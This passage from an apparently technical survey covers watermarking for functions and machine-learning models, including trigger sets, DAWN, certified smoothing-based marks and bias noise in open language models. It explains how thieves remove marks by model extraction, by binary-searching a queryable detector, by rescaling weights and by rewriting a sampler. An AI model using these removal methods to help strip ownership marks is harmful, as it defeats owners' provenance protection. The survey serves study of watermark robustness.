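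The thief may also change the answer on one of the test inputs, which would lead the owner to look for the mark in the wrong place. With 40 test inputs, the mark survives only if all 40 test answers and the answer at x* are unchanged. The probability of this is above 99.99% if the thief changes one answer in a million, but only about 1.3% if the thief changes one in ten.

Cohen and colleagues' full scheme withstands much larger changes. It also lets anyone extract the mark, although marking still requires a secret key. When the mark carries a message, an attacker may alter almost half of all the outputs. No scheme can do much better, because a thief with two programs that carry different messages could answer half of the inputs with one program and half with the other, leaving the extraction algorithm no basis for choosing between the messages.

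### Replacing obfuscation with lattices

In 2017, Kim and Wu showed how to watermark a pseudorandom function without obfuscation, assuming only that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. At x*, their restricted keys return a value from a secret, sparse set of outputs, and only someone with a testing key can recognise members of that set. The owner therefore doesn't have to write a special answer into the program and hide it.

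The trade-off is that marking and extraction both require secret keys, and the mark is guaranteed to survive only if an attacker changes a negligible share of the outputs. The scheme also fails completely against an attacker who can query the detector. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, regard this as a serious limitation because owners use extraction on programs that attackers may have made.

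The attack is a binary search for the smallest of the secret inputs. The thief builds a program that answers wrongly on every input below a cut-off and correctly on the rest. The detector detects the mark until the cut-off passes the smallest secret input. With 128-bit inputs, the search takes about 128 queries. A program that answers wrongly on that input alone then passes as unmarked. A detector that other people can query therefore can't rely on a fixed list of secret inputs.

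Quach and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 by protecting the correct answer at the special input instead of the input's location. On input x, their function outputs the value f(x) of a puncturable pseudorandom function and a ciphertext containing a special input z and the correct value f(z). Only the watermarking authority can decrypt the ciphertext. Marking replaces the key for f with a restricted key that gives a wrong answer at z.

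To test a suspect program, the authority runs it on many random inputs, decrypts the ciphertexts it receives, and checks whether the program gives the right value at z. A wrong value means the program is marked. To remove the mark, a thief has to restore the correct value, which the restricted key does not reveal. The thief can use the detector oracle to test guesses for f(z), but there are far too many possible values for this to help.

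The test needs only one intact ciphertext. If a thief ruins 99% of the outputs, a thousand random inputs will still turn up at least one good ciphertext in more than 99.99% of tests. In the simplest version of the scheme, the attacker may therefore change almost all of the outputs, as long as a polynomial fraction remains the same. A version that carries a message allows changes to just under half. (The complete construction adds another layer of encryption, because the repeated ciphertext would otherwise make the outputs easy to distinguish from random.)

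Anyone can mark a function in this scheme, but the authority can tell the outputs of every function in the family from random ones, including the outputs of unmarked functions. Quach and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already trust the authority. Kim and Wu disagree in *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices*, because the authority could recognise the outputs of users who had never dealt with it. Their 2019 scheme gives the authority a trapdoor that recovers the key k from any program close enough to F(k, ·). The authority calculates the special inputs from k and checks whether the program gives wrong outputs on them. The function's outputs look random even to the authority, except on a sparse set of inputs that users are very unlikely to choose.

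| Scheme | Main assumption | Share of outputs an attacker may change | Who can extract the mark | Withstands a detector oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2016 | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Almost half, with a message | Anyone | Yes |
| Kim and Wu, 2017 | LWE | A negligible share | Holder of the secret key | No |
| Quach and colleagues, without a message | Secure public-key encryption, for instance from LWE or factoring | Almost all | Holder of the secret key | Yes |
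| Quach and colleagues, with a message | LWE | Just under half | Holder of the secret key | Yes |
| Kim and Wu, 2019 | LWE, in a weaker form than earlier message-carrying schemes needed | Up to a set threshold | Holder of the secret key | Yes |

In 2019, Kim and Wu called public extraction from standard assumptions a major open problem. The preprint *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices* (Wang and Wang, 2021) proposed lattice-based schemes with public extraction. These schemes mark a function with constrained signatures, where a restricted signing key can sign only certain messages.

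### Why trained models are different

All of these schemes protect functions whose outputs nobody can predict. Cohen and colleagues proved that this unpredictability is necessary, because no such watermark can exist for a learnable function, one that an attacker can reproduce from examples or queries with a feasible amount of computation. Quach and colleagues mention tax preparation software as a program that it makes no sense to watermark in this way. In *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, Liu and Zhandry (2024) observed that provably secure watermarks still seem to be limited to cryptographic operations, such as computing pseudorandom functions, signing and decrypting. They extend these watermarks to larger protocols built from watermarkable parts.

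A trained model is more like the tax software than a pseudorandom function. The owner fits the model's weights to examples, and the model is useful because what it learns from them carries over to new inputs. Knowing a million outputs of a pseudorandom function doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

Adi and colleagues' marked and unmarked CIFAR-10 networks each classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, so they must have given the same correct answer on at least 86% of them. Cohen and colleagues' watermark remains in any program that agrees with the marked one on slightly more than half of its inputs. A watermark for image classifiers could not offer the same guarantee on ordinary images, because its detector would also have to flag the unmarked network, which would be a false positive.

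Classifiers also have too few possible outputs. Kim and Wu's 2019 scheme requires the number of possible outputs to grow faster than any polynomial, because otherwise an attacker could guess the correct value at the special input. With ten classes, a blind guess is right one time in ten. An attacker can usually do much better on a recognisable picture, because the label "automobile" on a clear photograph of a frog is obviously wrong, whereas the values of a pseudorandom function give no such clue.

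The cryptographic definitions also give every input equal weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of eight bits each, or 24,576 bits, and nearly every string of that length looks like static. A thief could change a network's answers on all the static without making it less useful. An owner who tests a stolen model on uniformly random inputs, as Quach and colleagues do with functions, therefore can't expect to find its original answers. The owner could instead use test inputs that resemble real photographs, but a thief can learn the original answers on those.

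Quach and colleagues could also choose which function to protect. They made the ciphertext part of every output, so a program that leaves it out no longer computes the function. The owner of a language model could attach a ciphertext to each reply, but a thief would delete it and keep the reply.

Obfuscating the whole model would not solve this, because a thief can train a copy on the model's answers without reading the code. Obfuscation could only hide an altered answer in the code, as researchers have used it to hide backdoors in networks. However, Cohen and colleagues' theorem treats any polynomial amount of such training as feasible, and copying a large model may still take substantial resources. A weaker guarantee is therefore still possible for trained models, namely that removing the mark takes about as many resources as learning the model again.

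## Copying a model's behaviour to escape its watermark

In a model extraction attack, a thief copies a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The thief collects inputs of the kind the model handles, sends them to the watermarked model, and trains a new model on the outputs. If the watermarked model is wrong on 6% of inputs and the copy's outputs differ from it on 3%, the copy is wrong on at most 9%.

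Copying works only if the task is learnable, which excludes pseudorandom functions but includes nearly everything people train models to do. The thief needs many inputs but not their correct labels, because the watermarked model supplies the answers. Copying takes about as much computing power as ordinary training.

The copy must also not inherit the mark. The limit on false positives doesn't guarantee this, because the marked model's answers may depend on the key. Whether the mark is copied depends largely on where it is. A mark in the weights, like that of Uchida and colleagues, should not carry over, because the copy starts from random weights. A trigger set should not carry over if none of the thief's inputs resemble the triggers. A mark in every answer, like the pattern in Claude's text, could well carry over, because the copy learns from marked answers.

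### Copying models with trigger sets

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the attack on trigger-set watermarks. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, equally between an owner and an attacker. The owner trained a marked network on one half. The attacker labelled images from the other half by querying that network 20,000 to 30,000 times, then trained a new network of the same design on those labels.

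The experiments used three kinds of trigger. The first was a set of 100 abstract images with various labels, as in Adi and colleagues' scheme. The second was ordinary images stamped with the word "TEST", and the third was ordinary images with a fixed pattern of noise added. Within each of these last two kinds, every image was assigned the same label. The marked networks gave the assigned labels almost every time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

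| Triggers | Arranged answers from the MNIST copy | Arranged answers from the CIFAR-10 copy |
|---|---|---|
| "TEST" stamp | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Noise pattern | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Abstract images | 8.6% | 20% |

The copies were at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the marked networks on MNIST and at most 3.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

The 20% match rate is too low to pass Adi and colleagues' test, which requires nearly all the arranged answers, but it is twice the chance rate. An unmarked network that matched each of the 100 labels independently with a probability of 10% would get at least 20 matches only about 0.2% of the time. A more lenient detector might therefore have found traces of the mark in this copy, though a single network is limited evidence.

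The experiment favoured the attacker, whose images came from the same collection as the owner's and whose network had the same design. But the attack used few queries. Supporters of trigger sets had cited an earlier extraction attack that needed about 100 queries per model parameter, or 100 million for a network with a million parameters. Shafieinejad and colleagues copied larger networks with a few thousand times fewer queries, and they doubt that limiting queries would stop such an attack.

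### The dispute over persistency

Adi and colleagues' proof that their watermark is unremovable assumes persistency, meaning that any method for removing the triggers could turn a useless model into an accurate one just as fast. Shafieinejad and colleagues object that Adi and colleagues did not prove this assumption, and say that their own attack shows it is false.

The copying attack is a counterexample to persistency as a general property. All its labels come from the model under attack, so copying a useless model produces a useless copy. The objection is strongest against a variant that Adi and colleagues suggested, in which attackers have unlimited computing power but little access to correct labels. The copying attack's only correct labels come from the marked model.

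The objection is weaker against the theorem itself, which covers only attackers with far less time than training takes. Copying took longer than the owner's training, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A white-box version comes closer to contradicting the theorem. It starts from the stolen weights, shrinks them until the triggers stop working, and then restores accuracy by fine-tuning on the watermarked model's answers. On CIFAR-10, this was three to nine times faster than the owner's training. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that determines whether this counts as "far less" time.

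Supporters of trigger sets also argued that anyone with the resources to remove a mark could have trained a model from scratch. Shafieinejad and colleagues reply that this ignores the cost of collecting and labelling data, which the thief largely avoids. I think they are right, so a limit on computing time alone misses part of what the owner wants to protect.

### Planting the mark in the answers

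*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to make the copy inherit a watermark. A system placed between the model and its customers gives wrong answers to a small share of queries, less than 0.5% in the paper's tests. A thief who trains on the answers also trains on these errors, which then serve as a trigger set.

The system combines each input with a secret key to compute a 256-bit number that looks random. If the first 128 bits fall below a threshold, the system changes the answer by using the other 128 bits to shuffle the probabilities of the most likely classes. The same input always gets the same answer, so customers can't detect a changed answer by repeating a query. They could still try slightly altered inputs, so the system can base its decision on a coarse summary of the input, which small alterations rarely change.

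The owner records the errors given to each customer and publishes a cryptographic commitment to them. If a suspicious model appears, a judge sends it the inputs from one customer's list and counts how many of the errors it repeats. In the main tests, the threshold for a match was half. For a model with ten classes, 109 planted errors keep the chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴, even if the owner checks the suspicious model against a million customers' lists. A model with 256 classes needs only 27, because a chance match is less likely.

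Szyller and colleagues tested the system against two published extraction attacks on six networks. Every copy repeated at least 71% of the planted errors, which was enough to identify it as a copy.

A thief can resist the mark by using training methods that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. In a separate test, a small CIFAR-10 network trained on data with 250 planted errors repeated 92% of them at the point where it was most accurate. With dropout, it repeated only 25%, while its best accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. Szyller and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to 20% in such cases. By their formula, an unrelated model would then have about a 1.7 in a million chance of reaching the threshold by luck, so an owner who checked a million customers' lists should expect one or two false matches. The formula errs on the high side, because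 an accurate model would usually give the correct answer and so match fewer errors than a random guesser.

Copying the copy is a more serious problem for the owner. The thief uses the first copy, which does not add errors on purpose, to label new inputs, then trains a second model on those labels. This second round requires no further queries to the owner's model. Szyller and colleagues tested this on three larger networks, using a different set of 100,000 photographs for each round. The second copies repeated only 10% to 18% of the planted errors and were 0.4 to 3.6 points less accurate than the first copies.

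The DAWN paper concedes that its system cannot protect a model from thieves with unlimited natural data. The system does better when data is hard to get, as medical images may be. In attacks on three smaller networks, the attacker had only a few real images and had to generate the rest, and the second copies were right on only 30% to 49% of test images. DAWN also does nothing against a thief who keeps the copy private, because the judge must be able to query it.

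### A watermark made of hard questions

These experiments don't show whether a cleverer mark could resist every attacker with less computing power than the owner. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues study this question for classifiers with yes-or-no outputs, measuring computing power by circuit size, the number of logic gates a computation needs. Their paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, has the same title as the earlier paper on the BOWS contest, apart from a comma.

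In their version of a watermark, the owner produces a model and a batch of test questions. A suspect receives both and has to answer the questions. Too many wrong answers count as evidence of theft. For a chosen error rate ε, the scheme must have four properties:

- Correctness: the model's error rate is at most ε.
- Uniqueness: someone with the owner's resources can answer the batch with an error rate of at most 2ε, for example by training a model from scratch.
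- Unremovability: nobody with only the thief's resources can do so.
- Undetectability: nobody with only the thief's resources can tell the test batch from ordinary inputs.

Here "undetectability" means that a thief cannot recognise the test questions, although elsewhere the term usually refers to the marked content. A thief who recognised a test could change the stolen model's answers for that test alone. Abstract images would make poor questions because they are easy to tell from photographs. DAWN's triggers would be harder to recognise because they are a customer's own queries.

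Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. An adversarial defence lets someone train an accurate model and then, for any batch of questions, either answer it with few errors or recognise it as an attack. The defence must not flag ordinary batches as attacks. A transferable attack is a batch of questions that looks ordinary but causes every model within a size limit, including independently trained ones, to make many errors.

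### Why one of the three must exist

The proof sets up a zero-sum game between an owner and a thief. The owner chooses a circuit that produces a model and a test batch. The thief chooses a circuit that answers a batch and can also raise an alarm. In each round, a fair coin flip determines whether the thief gets the test batch or ordinary inputs. On a test batch, the thief scores by answering well or by raising the alarm. On ordinary inputs, the thief must answer well without raising it. The thief also scores whenever the owner's model is inaccurate. The owner tries to keep the thief's score low.

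There are finitely many circuits of a given size. In any finite zero-sum game, each player has a best way of choosing at random among their strategies. The value of the game is the thief's average score when both players choose this way.

If the value is at least 19/24, the thief's best strategy provides an adversarial defence. The defender trains an accurate model and runs the thief's strategy alongside it. The defender treats the batch as an attack if the strategy raises an alarm or if its answers differ too often from the model's.

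If the value is below 19/24, the owner's best strategy has correctness, unremovability and undetectability. If it also has uniqueness, it is a watermark. If it doesn't, even people who train their own models with the owner's resources can't reliably answer the questions, so the owner can send the questions without the model as a transferable attack.

In the proof, a player's best strategy in the game may mix a vast number of circuits, but the player needs one circuit that can carry out the whole mixture. Lipton and Young proved that a much smaller mixture does almost as well. If each circuit has size s, the mixture needs about s·log s circuits, and combining them takes about s² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. A player with S gates can therefore secure the result only against opponents with fewer than about √S/log S gates.

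| What exists | Size of the party that uses it | Size of its opponents | Proven chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Below about √S/log S | The owner's model is accurate at least 42% of the time; a thief passes the test at most 79% of the time, and someone training from scratch can pass at least 87.5% of the time |
| Adversarial defence | About S | Below about √S/log S | Ordinary inputs raise no alarm at least 54% of the time; an attack succeeds unnoticed at most 46% of the time |
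| Transferable attack | S | Up to S | Each opponent makes too many errors at least 12.5% of the time |

These chances are much larger than the negligible ones in the removability games of Adi and colleagues or Christ and colleagues. An owner whose watermark only just met the definition might catch about one thief in five and accuse one honest developer in eight. The theorem is therefore better read as a result about what is possible than as a method for building a usable watermark.

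Głuch and colleagues construct an example of a transferable attack using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In their task, a hidden line through the centre of a circle divides the circle's points into two groups, and a model must learn which group each point belongs to. Half of the examples are encrypted. The attacker learns the line approximately from the unencrypted examples, picks points close to it, and encrypts them. Defenders can't see that these points are unusually close to the line, and they misclassify too many of them unless they have learned the line much more precisely than the attacker. For small enough ε, the attack works even against defenders with more computing power than the attacker.

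This example does not fit the theorem's setting exactly, because an encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers. Głuch and colleagues also show that any task with a transferable attack contains a form of cryptographic hardness, in which two kinds of data are easy to generate and statistically very different, but no circuit within the size limit can tell them apart.

### Tasks with bounded VC dimension

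More can be proved about tasks whose possible rules have a low VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider rules that answer "yes" only to numbers above some cut-off. They can give a single number either label, but none can answer "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. When the VC dimension is low, a few examples are enough to learn a rule from the class.

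Głuch and colleagues show that a defender with polynomial resources can resist attackers with unlimited computing power if the VC dimension grows at most polynomially with input length. The defender trains a model, then uses an existing algorithm that compares incoming questions with labelled examples and declines to answer suspicious ones. If the algorithm declines too many, the defender treats the batch as an attack. The result rules out transferable attacks on such defenders, assuming that finding a rule that fits the examples is feasible.

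Their other result is a watermark for one particular class of VC dimension d. It is meant to resist thieves with circuits of size d/100, while the owner needs circuits of size proportional to d/ε. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100d², and the correct answer is "yes" for exactly d of them. The owner finds some of the "yes" inputs and trains the model to answer "no" on a few of these. The test batch is either those few inputs or random ones, with equal probability. A thief can't tell which, so they don't know whether to reverse the model's answers, and they pass at most 56% of the time.

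The uniqueness proof for this watermark, which is meant to show that someone who trains from scratch passes 98% of the time, appears to contain a mistake. If d is a million, there are 10¹⁴ possible inputs, and even two billion examples cover only 0.002% of them. An honest developer will therefore almost certainly not have seen the owner's chosen inputs, and can't tell the two kinds of batch apart any better than the thief can. The proof treats the chosen inputs as unrelated to the correct labels, although the owner chose them because their label is "yes". If this reading is right, the example doesn't establish that a watermark and an adversarial defence can coexist. The main theorem does not depend on this example.

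### The size of the guarantee

Suppose that training a large model takes 10²⁴ operations, and count each operation as one gate. The square root of 10²⁴ is 10¹², and the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁴ is about 80. Dividing the first by the second gives about 10¹⁰. If S is the size of the training computation, as in the informal version of the theorem, the watermark is guaranteed to resist thieves who can perform at most about 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop can do in roughly a second.

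The formal version instead defines S as the owner's total compute budget for making the watermark, and requires training to take at most about √S/log S operations. This makes the guarantee more useful, because the thief's limit is then close to the computation needed for training. But for a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train, the owner would need a budget of about 3 × 10⁵² operations.

Circuit size is only a rough measure of the number of training operations, because a single multiplication can take a thousand gates and the theorem doesn't specify constant factors. At a thousand gates per operation, the thief's limit in the informal version would be about 4 × 10⁸ operations. The theorem also requires the limit to be large enough, up to a constant, for the thief to read the model. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each is about 10¹² bits, roughly a hundred times the limit of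 10¹⁰. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance for a model of that size, though it doesn't rule out a better watermark with a different proof.

The theorem also covers only classification. With two possible labels, anyone who can check an answer can also produce one. For a model that writes text, producing a good answer and judging one can differ greatly in difficulty, so the proof does not carry over. Głuch and colleagues conjecture that a version for generative models exists, but it may need new definitions, including one that specifies whether the attacker can consult a judge of quality.

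## A certified watermark that survives small changes to the weights

An owner who can't limit a thief's computing power can instead consider how far the thief would have to change the stolen weights to remove the watermark. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trigger-set watermark can survive every change shorter than a certain ℓ₂ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. For a network that classifies small photographs, the guarantee reaches a distance of about 1, but a single pass of ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights further than that.

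### Randomized smoothing

The proof uses randomized smoothing, which began as a defence against adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the technique in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the ordinary classifier gives the copies most often.

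Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a noisy copy "frog" with probability p. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance ε, the cloud of noisy copies also shifts by ε but still overlaps the original cloud. The probability of "frog" is then still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), whatever shape the set of "frog" images has. Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst case is a set with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so "frog" keeps its majority for any shift shorter than 2.33σ.

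*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives the general formula for this certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The defender has to estimate both probabilities by sampling. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies.

### From pixels to weights

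Bansal and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead of the image. Let θ be the network's weights and f(θ) its trigger accuracy, the share of trigger images that get the arranged answer. To test a suspect network, the owner makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in each copy, and measures f for each one. The owner then uses the median of these values to decide whether the network carries the mark.

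Write h₅₀(θ) for the median and h_q(θ) for the value that separates the worst fraction q of the copies from the rest. For every change δ shorter than ε,

h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ), where q = Φ(−ε/σ).

The right-hand side depends only on the owner's network, so the owner can calculate it before any theft. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, q is about 15.9%. If the owner sorts 10,000 noisy copies from worst to best, the trigger accuracy of roughly the 1,587th copy is a floor for any stolen version within a distance of 1. In practice, the owner uses a slightly lower rank to allow for sampling error.

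The proof uses the same fact about shifted clouds. For any accuracy y below the floor, at most 15.9% of the noisy copies of the original score y or less. Moving the weights by a distance of 1 can raise that share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 1) = Φ(0) = 50%. At least half of the noisy copies of the stolen network therefore score above y, so their median cannot fall below y.

The argument holds however the thief found δ, even if the thief knew the trigger set and had unlimited computing time. But the owner must add noise to the suspect model's weights, so the guarantee requires white-box access, although trigger sets normally need only black-box access.

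### Training and certified radii

The guarantee is useful only if the network still recognises its triggers under heavy noise, so Bansal and colleagues trained it to do so. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on half of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, keeping the other half for the attacker. The first five epochs were ordinary training, and each later epoch also included the trigger images. For each batch of triggers, they added noise to the weights at 20 levels, rising from 0.05 to 1, with 100 random draws at each level. They then updated the weights once, using the average of the resulting gradients. They increased the noise gradually because adding a lot at once makes training unstable.

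The triggers were images with text over them, images with added noise, or images from an unrelated collection. At a distance of 0.4, the certified trigger accuracy was at least 91% for all three kinds on both datasets. On MNIST it fell to 4% or less at a distance of 0.8. CIFAR-10 networks did better, with at least 93% at 0.8 and between 35% and 51% at 1. More noise in training extended the radius but made the network less accurate, as the results for CIFAR-10 with text triggers show:

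| Noise level σ | Accuracy on test images | Certified trigger accuracy at distance 0.8 | At 1.0 | At 1.2 | At 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 84.56% | 97% | 63% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.18% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

Without noise in training, accuracy on test images was 89.3%. At σ = 1.5, the same training settings no longer worked.

The certified distance also depends on the detection threshold. In some tests, Bansal and colleagues used a threshold of 30%. This seems safe, since Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023), in *IPCert*, ran the same kind of noisy test on 50 independently trained networks and found that they gave at most 16% of the arranged answers. At this threshold, the certified distance is at least 1 for σ = 1 and at least 1.2 for σ = 1.2.

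### The claim that cleverness does not help

The University of Maryland, where most of the researchers worked, announced an "unremovable watermark". In *UMD Researchers Create Unremovable Watermark to Secure Intellectual Property*, Nunez quotes one of them, Tom Goldstein, as saying "It doesn't matter how clever you are" unless the change to the weights is "very large". Nunez adds that removing the watermark would take major changes "that compromise the model itself".

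Goldstein is right about cleverness within the certified radius, but a change doesn't have to be very large to fall outside it. Bansal and colleagues found that one epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate (the size of each training step) and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. After ten epochs, the distances were 8.45 and 45.73. The researchers estimate that an attacker leaves the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each weight by about 0.0003.

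The theorem also doesn't show that removal compromises the model, because it concerns only trigger accuracy. Bansal and colleagues support this part of the claim with an experiment. They searched for the most damaging weight change of each length and found that one of length 1.8 could reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. They conclude that certifying a larger radius would be meaningless. This doesn't follow, because a thief wants to keep the model accurate and will choose a different direction. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-10 network for 50 epochs, which moved its weights by 15.76, and it still classified 92% of test images correctly.

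Extending the guarantee to a distance of 16 would require much more noise, and a network that could still recognise its triggers under that noise. With σ = 1, the certificate would depend on the worst 6 in 10⁵⁸ noisy copies, and the owner would have to test more than 10⁵⁷ copies to expect to see one of them.

The university's article also gives the odds of two models matching on ten trigger images by chance as 1 in 10 billion. That is correct if each image has its own random label from ten classes. But in the text and noise trigger sets, every image has the same label, so an unrelated network that happened to associate the added text with that label would match on all ten.

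### Attacks beyond the certified radius

A certificate is only a lower bound, so a mark may survive much larger changes. Bansal and colleagues attacked their networks for 50 epochs and read the mark both with and without the added noise. They compared it with an ordinary trigger set embedded without noise.

| Attack | Ordinary trigger set | Certified mark, read without noise | Certified mark, read with noise |
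|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning at the higher rate | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, training on the marked network's answers | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with a penalty on the weights | 8% | 27% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at the higher rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The noisy test still found every trigger after fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 weights dozens of times further than the certified radius. But the mark failed completely on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The penalty on the weights also defeated the noisy test on all three datasets. Bansal and colleagues suggest this may be because it moved the weights further. Another possible reason is that such penalties usually shrink the weights, so the same amount of noise does more damage.

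They also gave 11 other attacks an hour each, about the time it takes to train a new network. An attack succeeded if it kept test accuracy above 82% and brought trigger accuracy below 30%. No attack defeated both ways of reading the mark, but several defeated one. Retraining only the last layer reduced the noisy reading to 0% in 32 seconds and slightly improved the network's accuracy, but the plain reading stayed at 100%. Fine-tuning all the layers reduced the plain reading to 15% in 99 seconds but left the noisy reading at 96%. An owner should therefore use both readings. These experiments don't show whether a thief could defeat both by combining the two attacks.

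### Distant weights, same function

Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. For example, a network with two hidden nodes that computes 2·max(0, 5x) + 1·max(0, −4x) has weights (5, −4, 2, 1). Swapping the two nodes gives (−4, 5, 1, 2), which is 12.8 from the original but computes exactly the same function. Multiplying the first two weights by 10 and dividing the last two by 10 moves the weights by 57.7 and also leaves the function unchanged. A thief can make either change to a large network without any training data.

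Reordering defeats marks like that of Uchida and colleagues unless the owner first restores the order, as *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposes. Bansal and colleagues' mark doesn't need this step because the noise has the same standard deviation for every weight, so a reordered network gives the same distribution of trigger accuracies as the original. The certificate therefore covers a small region around the original network and around every reordered copy. In their tests, an attack called feature shuffling left both readings at 100%.

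Rescaling is more dangerous to the certified test. If a thief divides one layer's weights by 1,000 and multiplies the next layer's by 1,000, noise with σ = 1 will overwhelm the first layer. The noisy test would then probably miss the mark, even though the network behaves exactly as before. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the weights have moved far outside the certified radius. The plain trigger test would still work, and the owner could restore the original scale before adding noise. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) uses a related check, which looks for a reordering and rescaling that aligns a recovered network with the original.

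A small change to the weights can also damage a watermark more than a much larger one. Jiang and colleagues searched for the small change that best removes the watermark from networks with ordinary trigger sets, assuming the attacker knows the triggers. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 2 removed nearly all the arranged answers while keeping the network accurate. Fine-tuning moved the weights almost eight times as far, yet 61% of the arranged answers survived.

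### Certificates since 2022

Jiang and colleagues improved the noisy test by taking a vote among the copies on each trigger image, instead of scoring each copy on the whole set. With σ = 1, they certified all the triggers on CIFAR-10 up to a distance of 1.25. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended certificates to other ways of measuring distance, including the largest change to any single weight. Its certified radius does not shrink as the number of weights grows.

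In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) extended certified watermarks to image generators. They marked Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from text, by training it so that a private classifier labels its pictures of cats as dogs, although the pictures look normal to people. During training and testing, they added more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most, so the certified region is an ellipsoid that allows larger changes to those layers.

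Their certified radius is 1.43 to 1.68, depending on the noise level, compared with at most 0.81 when every layer gets equal noise. These radii are measured in standard deviations of the noise, which average only 0.01. In a layer with average noise, the certificate covers a plain distance of about 0.015, far less than the roughly 1 in Bansal and colleagues' work. Relative to the noise, the radius has grown only modestly since 2022. In tests, the watermark survived much larger changes than the certificate covers. After an attack that moved the weights by 0.8, the noisy test still detected the watermark 96.5% of the time, with a false positive rate of one in a million.

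Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, replace the radius with a condition on the data. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across its input. If the input is constant across the image, every training step changes all the weights in one grid by the same amount, so the differences between them stay fixed. A mark in those differences survives any amount of such training. It also keeps its form when a thief reorders or rescales the filters. But real inputs vary, and Tang and colleagues show only that the mark stays nearly constant for inputs that vary slowly. The condition also doesn't constrain a thief who edits the weights directly.

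None of these guarantees covers a thief who trains a new model from random weights on the marked model's answers. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a certified ownership test for that case. The owner adds Gaussian noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each input. The test measures how much a suspect model's embeddings reveal about the owner's and treats a score above a threshold as evidence of copying. The chance of error falls exponentially as the number of test inputs grows. But the bound on missed copies applies only to copies whose true score is above the threshold, and the theorem doesn't rule out an accurate copy with a lower score.

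## Gaussian marks in the weights of open language models

The developer of an open language model publishes its weights, so every user has the access that only a thief had in the earlier cases. Users could then remove a text watermark like Claude's. The network only computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate code, called the sampler, uses the secret key to pick one. With a few lines of code, users who run the model on their own computers can write a sampler that ignores the key and draws tokens from the same probabilities. This does not reduce quality, because it restores the unmarked model exactly.

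The owner of an open model has to change the network so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. Christ and colleagues do this by adding random noise to a small part of the last layer. They prove that an attacker who knows too little about the original weights can remove the noise only by making a much larger change than the owner did.

### Noise in the output biases

The last layer of a language model computes a score for each token, and in some models it adds a constant, called the token's bias, to each score. For each token i, Christ and colleagues draw a number Δᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, then add it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the secret key. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so with ε = 0.5, a token whose Δᵢ is one standard deviation above zero becomes about 65% more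 likely relative to the others, and a token one standard deviation below becomes about 39% less likely.

To test a suspect model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's and takes the inner product of the difference with Δ. For an unmodified copy of the marked model, the difference is Δ, so the result is the sum of the squares of Δ's entries, about ε²n for a vocabulary of n tokens. The detector reports a mark if the result is at least τε²n, where τ is a fraction such as one half, and if the suspect's biases lie within a certain distance of the marked ones.

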